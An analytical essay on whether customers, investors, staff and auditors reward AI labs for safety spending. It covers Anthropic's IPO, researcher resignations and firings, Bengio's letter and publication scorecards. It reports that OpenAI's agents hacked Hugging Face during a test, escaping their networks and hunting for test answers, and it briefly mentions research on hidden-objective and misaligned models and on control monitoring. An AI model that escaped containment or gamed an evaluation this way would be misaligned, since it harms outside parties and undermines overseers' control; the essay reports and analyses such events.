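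Some experts gave Anthropic less credit than its new users did. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess" by exaggerating what the technology could do. In her view, Anthropic had helped persuade the military to use unreliable systems for dangerous work and was now objecting to the result.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

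On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their own networks and searched for answers to the test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

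The break-in helps test whether safety failures cost labs money, because it exposed work that buyers normally can't see. After 21 July, any buyer could know that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents and that an outside company had been harmed as a result. Under the repeat-sale argument, OpenAI should then have started to lose some of the extra profit it earned from its good reputation.

The table sets figures from before the break-in, or soon after it, beside later ones, with those for Anthropic as a comparison.

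| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Above $40 billion (mid-August) | $50 billion (October) |
| OpenAI's valuation | About $852 billion (spring) | $1.25 trillion (October, a target) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | About $11.6 billion (April to June) | $16.8 billion (July to September) |
| Anthropic's valuation | $965 billion (May) | About $1.5 trillion (November) |

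OpenAI's figures are much weaker. The $50 billion comes from one unnamed person who told Reuters what OpenAI had told investors while trying to raise money from them (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Axios had reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was already near $70 billion. Reuters' source gave $70 billion as OpenAI's projection for the end of the year, so the two reports may have described different things. The $1.25 trillion is the valuation, before the new money, that OpenAI reportedly hoped to get, and investors had not agreed to it. The Business Times' August figure dates from about three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so it may already include some early losses.

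Even allowing for all this, OpenAI's revenue does not seem to have fallen after the break-in, but this doesn't show that the break-in cost the company nothing. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, in September. It had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, which it said had increased usage. If the incident had driven away customers worth 5 per cent of revenue, the company would have reached $50 billion instead of about $52.6 billion, and outsiders could not have noticed the difference.

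A comparison with Anthropic, which sold similar products in the same market, does not clearly solve this problem. Anthropic's growth slowed just when OpenAI's failure should have sent customers its way. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, whereas the company's figure for the first half of the year implies that revenue more than doubled between the first and second. He attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's weaker models that summer, the strength of Astra and Anthropic's terms for keeping customers' data, and thinks growth probably picked up again later in the year. If he is right, differences in model quality affected revenue far more than the break-in did.

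Anthropic was a poor comparison, however, because on 30 July it disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack had little reason to think that Anthropic's containment was better. If the incidents damaged trust in AI companies generally, as Anthropic warned investors such an incident could, both labs would have lost sales, and comparing them would not reveal the loss.

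The effect of a scandal on a lab's income also depends on which customers leave. Apptopia found that about half of casual users of AI apps stop using them each month, while almost none of the heaviest users do. About 68 per cent of heavy users are still heavy users a month later, and most of the rest use the apps less. A boycott can therefore sharply increase uninstalls among people who might soon have left anyway, but barely reduce income from people who rely on the product every day. Much of OpenAI's profit may come from the users least likely to leave, which would lower the ceiling in the repeat-sale condition.

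OpenAI bore other costs. By the end of September it had held back a new model after poor safety test results, and Altman had signalled that the company would not sell shares to the public while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Brockman believed OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027. Raising public money several months later could be expensive, especially as Anthropic got there first. But OpenAI's managers chose these costs themselves, and falling technology shares that autumn gave any company another reason to wait.

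### What business customers can check

Firms choose AI more carefully than people choosing a free app, and they bring in far more revenue. Because Anthropic counts on people who like Claude to promote it at work, the Pentagon episode could also have brought in business customers. Data from Ramp, which tracks what firms pay for, shows that 56 per cent of organisations that bought from any generative AI supplier in March 2026 paid Anthropic, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. But the dispute happened only at the end of that year. Over the same year, OpenAI's share fell by only about 2 points, to 84 per cent.

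Those two shares add up to 140 per cent, so at least 40 per cent of the organisations paid both companies. A firm with two suppliers can punish one by moving some of its work to the other, without cancelling a contract. Ramp's count would not show this, because it records only whether a firm pays a supplier, not how much work it sends there.

A few corporate customers matter much more than the rest. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and the Los Angeles Times notes that neither had a long-term contract. Losing them could hurt Anthropic more than a boycott by millions of casual users. Large buyers can also demand things that individuals cannot, such as a private briefing on an incident or their own tests of a model.

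When such buyers ask for safety, they often mean data security. A firm that sends confidential documents to a model wants to know who can read them and how long the supplier keeps them. It can write the answers into the contract and sue if the supplier breaches it. Mowshowitz's remark about Anthropic's data terms suggests that customers do act on such terms. Buyers can't get equally definite terms for alignment. A supplier could delete every document on schedule and still sell a model that would deceive its user in some rare situation, and the buyer couldn't learn from any clause how likely that is.

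The two concerns overlap more when customers let models act for them. An agent with access to a firm's email, code and payments can leak data or break things by pursuing the wrong goal, even without an attack from outside. Rolfes, the analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, calls rogue behaviour an operational risk that grows as agents gain independence and access to real systems. He expects it to lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower adoption and lost trust among business customers. Buyers will then have a selfish reason to care about alignment, at least for failures in their own firms. They will have much less reason to care about what a lab's unreleased models do inside the lab, where the Hugging Face attack began.

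### What investors paid for

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the market would reward safety work, but gave little evidence. "We believe building reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems is a collective responsibility," the company wrote. It also described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, and did not disclose how much it spends on this work. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic also said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

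The company indicated that safety work might bring in money, but it was much more definite about new models. It said that they drive customers' usage, and so its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic intends to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, although it will admit outside evaluators whether or not others do. People who bought the shares therefore never had to decide whether to pay for a delay that Anthropic's rivals did not share.

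Anthropic's investors accepted limits on their power to object to its decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its registration statement gives the founders' single special share 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects the majority of the board. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal status could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

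Anthropic's initial public offering went well, even if investors discounted the shares because of the company's public purpose. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78, and it sold far more shares than planned. Including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day. Nobody knows what an identical company without the public purpose would have fetched, so the sale does not show whether investors treated safety as an asset, a cost or neither.

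Anthropic's expected valuation before the sale is more informative. It fell after financial news and a market decline, but not after the warning of "existential risks to humanity" that Reuters reported on 28 September. In early October, prospective buyers still thought a fair valuation might be as high as $2 trillion, The Paypers reports. They lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. On 5 November an index of large technology companies fell by 6.4 per cent, and the valuation under discussion fell again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

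Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's leaders had been talking about catastrophic risk for years, so investors learned little from the warning. Companies selling shares also list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over one they leave out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

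Investors were equally relaxed in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a critical blog post, compares the company's valuation at three points: about $4 billion when it made the pledge in 2023, $380 billion in the month it dropped it, and $965 billion three months later. The post does not claim a causal link, and Anthropic's rapidly growing sales are enough to explain the rise. But it is hard to find any sign in those prices that investors had valued the pledge.

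Economists usually measure investors' reactions to news with an event study, which compares a share's movement after the news with what the wider market's movement would predict. Suppose a lab's shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, and on the day of an accident the market falls by 2 per cent and the lab's shares by 8 per cent. The market explains 3 percentage points of the lab's fall, and the accident perhaps the other 5. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, 5 per cent is $65 billion, which would be a powerful reason to prevent accidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July, so economists cannot use daily share prices to estimate how much the companies' owners thought the summer's break-ins would cost.

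Anthropic's listing makes that measurement possible for future incidents, with two limits. First, an accident that frightens people about all AI would also pull down the wider market, because technology companies make up so much of it, and the calculation would attribute some of the accident's effect to the market. Second, the danger that most worries alignment researchers is that AI kills everyone, and Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. An investor who expects to lose everything then, whatever they own, has no financial reason to pay more for the shares of a lab that makes it less likely.

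## What hiring and resignations show about safety as a recruiting tool

Customers and investors can't punish a lab for neglecting safety if they never learn of it, but the lab's own researchers often find out, and labs compete hard to hire researchers. If enough of them prefer a careful employer, a lab with a good reputation for safety can hire them for less, or hire people its rivals couldn't get. That gives the lab a reason to fund safety work that its customers never see.

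### What researchers might give up in pay

A compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up in exchange for something else they value in a job. It can also be the extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks. Adam Smith observed that the public executioner earned more for his work than any common tradesman because people detested the job.

Compensating differentials are hard to measure because the strongest candidates tend to get both better pay and better conditions, which can make pleasant jobs appear to pay more. Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that each biologist received near the end of a postdoctoral post. Firms that let their scientists publish and take part in the wider research community offered the same scientist less money than firms that did not.

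Stern's finding about biologists applies only partly to AI labs. A biologist could find out before accepting a job whether the firm allowed publication, but a candidate at a lab can't check whether its monitoring team has enough people. The biologists were also accepting lower pay to do work that others could see. If AI researchers have similar tastes, a lab could recruit them for lower pay by letting them publish, without doing any more of the safety work that outsiders can't see.

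Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers who could each earn $1 million a year elsewhere, and each accepts 10 per cent less because they believe the lab is careful. The lab would save $100 million a year. These numbers are invented, but $1 million is plausible. Visa filings show base salaries for Anthropic's technical staff from about $134,000 to $1.38 million, before bonuses and shares, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic cree que los nuevos empleados llegarían a Claude* (2026).

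If the same people would come anyway at full pay, the lab would spend at most $100 million a year on safety to keep their good opinion. That would pay for about 110 more researchers at the discounted rate, but only a little over two weeks of Anthropic's safety computing, at the upper estimate of $600 million for the third quarter of 2026. A postponed launch that lost Anthropic 1 per cent of that quarter's revenue would cost even more, at $168 million.

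The ceiling on what a lab could gain from a reputation for safety is higher if some researchers would refuse to work at a careless lab at any salary. Suppose the reputation brings in 20 such people, each worth $10 million a year more to the lab than the person it would otherwise have hired. That adds $200 million a year and triples the total. Meta reportedly offered several Anthropic employees tens of millions of dollars, so a few researchers seem to be worth that much to a lab.

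Researchers' opinions could also give labs a stronger incentive to do hidden safety work than customers' opinions, because staff are much more likely to notice neglect. Under the repeat-sale condition with a discount factor of 0.9, a pay saving of $100 million a year can sustain about $82 million of safety spending if staff have a 50% chance each year of discovering neglect and would then stop accepting lower pay. A rent of $5 billion a year from customers could sustain only about $45 million if customers had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of finding out.

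### What the hiring figures show

The most cited figures on hiring come from the venture-capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to follow people who had joined the leading labs at least two years earlier. Two years after joining, 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

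These figures fit the idea that researchers prefer a careful lab, but they would look much the same if safety played no part. DeepMind's figure was within two points of Anthropic's, and DeepMind had other ways of keeping people. Fortune (2025) describes reports that it was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own.

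The ratios also depend on the size of each company. Suppose OpenAI had 3,000 engineers, Anthropic had 1,000, and 2 per cent of each group moved to the other company in a year. Sixty people would move to Anthropic and 20 to OpenAI, a ratio of 3 to 1, even though neither company was more attractive. SignalFire accepts that DeepMind's ratio is partly due to its larger staff. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies, and its shares may be worth more later.

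SignalFire hardly mentions safety in its own explanations. It credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working, and the popularity of Claude among software developers, who often want to work on products they already use. The numbers come from profiles that people write themselves, and SignalFire, which invests in technology companies, benefits from being known for its data. The numbers also describe people who had joined by about 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller than when it listed its shares in November 2026 with 5,300 employees.

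Anthropic's recruiters give safety more of the credit. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, who ran Anthropic's recruiting for sales and related jobs, said the company was willing to turn away excellent candidates who didn't share its mission. According to the same article, 88 per cent of people offered technical jobs accepted, as did 95 per cent of those offered sales and marketing jobs. But Anthropic interviews every candidate about its values before making an offer, so those who get offers are already the most likely to accept. It would also be odd for sales and marketing candidates to accept more often than technical candidates if safety were the main attraction, unless they had fewer rival offers.

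The figures would be much more informative if they separated safety researchers from everyone else. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after accusing OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. If many others shared his reasons, moves from OpenAI to Anthropic should have risen after he left, especially among alignment researchers, but a single ratio for all engineers can't show whether they did.

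### Recruits who come for the money

By 2026 it was even harder to separate the mission from the pay as reasons for joining. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and Anthropic has not commented publicly, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*.

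The size of employees' stakes shows why he might worry. At the price Anthropic set for its public offering, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders, about one in nine, each held more than $100 million (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). By the end of November the shares had risen by about a quarter, which took the average stake to roughly $50 million.

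A compensating differential is visible only when the careful employer pays less. Someone who cared only about money had good reason to join Anthropic before it listed, so joining it is no longer evidence of a sacrifice. The same doubt applies to the employees who turned down Meta. Amodei reportedly refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it unfair to reward a handful of people, and many stayed anyway. They may have stayed out of conviction, but they also kept shares in a company that investors later valued at more than $1 trillion.

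Anthropic asks candidates about their motives in interviews. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. By Spence's reasoning, the answer is a poor signal, since a candidate who wants the money can say the right thing as easily as one who doesn't, and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The question may also screen out candid applicants more reliably than greedy ones. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the shares became worthless, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it.

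### What staff reveal when they leave

New recruits can discover within months whether a lab lives up to its reputation. Customers and future candidates find out only if someone tells them, and the most public way to tell them is to resign and explain why.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes him on the pressure his team faced "to set aside what matters most". The remark is worrying from someone in his position, but it includes no example of a decision or safeguard that suffered. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, his letter also discussed several connected crises well beyond Anthropic, including bioterrorism, and he wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to at the company.

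Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and his post about it drew more than 100 million views. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

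In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also said that senior people at the labs were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press. If he is right, a researcher choosing between the two companies would find more concern about the risks at Anthropic, but not necessarily more caution.

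In an interview for Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was concerned about what the pressure would lead to. His testimony is therefore better evidence of attitudes inside the company than of neglected safeguards. He had also been there for only four months.

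David Robinson's essay about leaving OpenAI in October was more detailed because of his former job. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He argued that fixing faults after release makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slower planning.

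Robinson also doubted that his former colleagues could bring this about, and said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Because he had worked on safety inside a leading lab, his view casts doubt on recruitment as a motive. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that speaking out was his own decision.

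Counting public resignations over safety is a poor way to estimate how careful a lab is. A third of OpenAI's recruits in SignalFire's data had left within two years, and few people who change jobs publish an essay about it. Those who do are likely to be the most alarmed. But the silence of the rest is weak evidence that they are content, because speaking out can do them serious harm.

### What keeps insiders quiet

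Losing shares is probably the largest of these costs. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. That makes his warning more credible than it would be from someone who held Anthropic shares, although he kept shares in OpenAI.

Shares also discourage employees who stay from publicly disclosing neglected safety work. If a disclosure cut Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent, the average employee's $40 million stake would lose $2 million. An employee who expected that loss might raise the problem only privately. That could be enough to fix it, but outsiders wouldn't find out. But employees' shares also give them a reason to prevent a disaster that would make the shares worthless.

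In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have pressured staff into signing, since they had no way of knowing that.

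The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked labs not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

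OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. The reason is disputed. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

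Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account that a manager told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, that the breach of trust went beyond what the three described, and that it would not argue the matter in public.

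Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the evidence. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to METR even if OpenAI acted fairly. METR's investigation showed the public how large the attack had been, and it depended on people like Korbak. A researcher who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed may have fewer of them, which would make outsiders less likely to discover neglect. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which might replace informal contacts with an authorised channel.

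### Bargaining power

Researchers can influence a lab without resigning. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviews six years of AI researchers pressing their employers and governments over the ethics of the technology. Belfield attributes their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which they had because many employers wanted a limited supply of skilled people.

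The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Within a few months, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of principles for its use of AI. The employees influenced a contract over which nobody outside the company had much leverage.

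Alignment spending is harder for employees to bargain over than a contract. Google's employees could ask the company to end a particular contract and see whether it did. Staff who think a lab spends too little on monitoring have to agree on how much would be enough, and Coxon's description of OpenAI suggests that many of their colleagues don't share the worry. Researchers may not stay scarce either, now that AI systems carry out some of the labs' research.

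Insiders can make specific demands because they know what work is at risk. The three researchers OpenAI had dismissed wrote to its board and safety committees, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor what its models are thinking and to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI publicly agreed that an industry-wide commitment on monitoring was necessary and had to include OpenAI. Such a promise requires little of the company until somebody checks it, but the remaining staff can hold the company to it.

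In July 2026, lab employees addressed the speed of AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a lab would lose a lot by dismissing every signatory. Speed is also a good subject for such a letter because outsiders can partly check whether a lab has slowed down. Writing about the wider argument in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of how fast AI would advance anyway. He adds that many people became far more alarmed about the labs' supervision and safety culture as details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged. That accident may have changed more minds than anything employees had said.

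Amodei claims that recruits also change the companies they reject. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the rivals they turned down. According to Fore, Amodei said at a 2024 conference that a rival gets sick of hearing this after about five candidates and soon has a team doing the same thing. In November 2026 he wrote that the method works almost every time. If so, this is the clearest mechanism behind the race to the top, because a rival's managers learn which practice drew away a researcher they wanted.

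Mowshowitz likes the idea, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he suggests that candidates may mention a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that rivals may then overrate how much it matters to recruits. The sample is also one-sided, because rivals hear from people who turned them down for Anthropic, but nobody asks people who joined a rival because it moved faster to tell Anthropic. And candidates can only cite practices they knew about before they joined, so the method encourages rivals to copy visible work, and a rival could satisfy candidates by creating a team with the right name.

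### What the recruits go on to do

A safety reputation can attract people whose work makes AI more capable. Coxon thought AI could kill everyone within a few years, and his job was to train more powerful models. Anthropic hired other leading researchers in 2026, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. Jumper's move from Google DeepMind came two days after another of its best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer, announced he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). These moves alone don't show why the researchers made them, and researchers of that rank can choose an employer for its computing power or its colleagues.

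Suppose a lab's reputation brings it 100 extra researchers, and it assigns 10 to alignment and 90 to building better models. The lab has more alignment staff, but it may also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and so may competitors trying to keep up. Whether the world is safer depends on how much the alignment researchers can do in the time available. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the race to the top, since he thinks Anthropic's example leads other labs both to copy its safety practices and to race harder.

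A lab can move people between capability and alignment work, as Anthropic did late in 2026. Capability researchers who joined for the mission may be more willing to switch to alignment. But nothing prevents a lab from moving them back when a competitor gets ahead.

Career concerns could also draw recruits who work only on safety towards publishable topics, even in a lab whose managers wanted more monitoring. Researchers change jobs often enough that many need to think about how they will look to their next employer, who can read their papers but can't easily judge how well they ran a monitoring system. Confidentiality rules may also stop them from describing that work. In the two-task model, this adds a second reward for visible work, which goes to the researchers themselves.

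Safety researchers whose work stays hidden give up the chance to publish, which the biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay to get. A lab would therefore have to pay them extra, and it can also promote them and give them references that describe what they did. This makes visible safety work cheaper to staff than hidden work.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that the labs' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks the chief executives have talked about the danger for years without doing enough, and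 that governments will not regulate in time.

Bengio says he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his research and needed to believe it was harmless. He suspects that people at the labs may be reasoning the same way, and quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and focused on making their own part as safe as they could. If he is right, working at a careful lab can make people feel better about the race without changing it.

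Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Amodei would put the case more strongly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so it matters a great deal who those people are. Both men also have an interest in whether researchers stay, because Amodei needs them and so does LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

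If many safety-minded researchers took Bengio's advice, the labs would lose some of their motive to spend on alignment. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers each accept $100,000 a year less to work somewhere careful, and the other 700 have no preference. The lab saves $30 million a year. If 200 of the 300 leave and their replacements don't care about safety, the saving falls to $10 million. The lab would also lose two-thirds of the people most likely to notice neglect and object to it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described how, when the people who care most about an organisation's quality leave first, those who remain put less pressure on it to improve.

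Departures could also do good in ways this sum leaves out. Researchers who leave can work for outside evaluators or regulators, who need people with experience of the labs' systems to catch neglect. Some would take scarce skills away from developing more powerful models, as Coxon did. And a lab that lost 200 researchers at once might offer a great deal to keep the next 200, though it could offer money rather than safety work.

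The prospect of resignations gives a lab more reason to improve safety if doing so would persuade researchers to stay. Bengio's advice applies to every frontier company, so a lab could not keep researchers who followed it by monitoring its models better or delaying a launch. Researchers who threatened to leave unless the lab admitted outside evaluators by a certain date would give it a reason to admit them. Coxon's appeal was closer to this, since he urged researchers to use the moment to demand different terms.

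## What scorecards, publication counts and audits reveal

Most customers, investors and job candidates never examine a lab themselves. Researchers and campaigners have tried to do it for them by counting safety papers, scoring promises and grading published policies. Their results are easy to compare, but nearly all rely on documents the labs chose to release.

### What the labs chose to publish

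Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers represent) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
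| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

To explain the pattern, they considered how each topic affects a lab's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots more helpful, less offensive and less likely to produce illegal material. Interpretability does little for a lab's reputation with customers, who rarely notice it, but it impresses technical candidates and so helps with hiring. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, perhaps more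 because of its history and values than because of any incentive that all labs share.

Building a small misaligned model on purpose, to study it as biologists study mice in place of people, looked unattractive to a lab. The results could alarm the public and give legislators a reason to act. They could also make the lab easier to sue, since a court may find a company negligent if it knew about a danger. Liability worked well in the experimental markets, where sellers already knew what each buyer needed. An AI lab has to investigate to learn about a danger, so liability that depends on what it knew gives it a reason not to investigate.

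A count of papers leaves out private work and gives a short paper the same weight as a project that took a team a year. The search also missed some published work. For example, the papers on Google DeepMind's tests for cooperation between AI systems did not meet the search criteria, for reasons such as a title without the right keywords.

### How the forecast has fared

Delaney and colleagues predicted that labs would keep neglecting research on deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They expected modest growth in work on control, honesty, power-seeking and the removal of dangerous knowledge from models.

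The prediction about misaligned models looks the weakest. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked other researchers to find it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad answers. The forecast included the possibility that Anthropic would continue this research, but not that OpenAI would join in, possibly because striking demonstrations of misalignment impress the same technical candidates as interpretability does.

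The prediction about control was more accurate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes monitoring and access restrictions that should limit harm even if a model is misaligned. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were monitoring their own agents on a large scale. But much of that effort goes into running systems rather than writing papers, so a second publication count could miss most of it.

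Labs now have more reason to study how AI systems interact. The forecast assumed that nobody would know whom to blame when several companies' systems failed together, but all of the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in belonged to OpenAI. A few prominent papers and one accident aren't enough to show how the shares have changed, though. That would take a new count under the same rules.

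### Scoring promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

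Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI at 83, Anthropic at 80 and Apple at 13. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on only about three-quarters of the answers, partly because the promises were so vague, and the team then settled the rest.

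Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Its detailed results show an average of 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has full marks there. If Palantir's score were zero, the average would be 17 per cent.

A zero could mean that a company neglects security, that it publishes nothing about its security, or that the promise hardly applied to it, since some of the 16 companies build few models. Suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, 40 per cent of those publish evidence of it, and 5 per cent of the careless ones publish something just as convincing. A company that publishes nothing then has a 39 per cent chance of being careful, so its silence is only weak evidence of carelessness. If 90 per cent of careful companies published evidence,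 that chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

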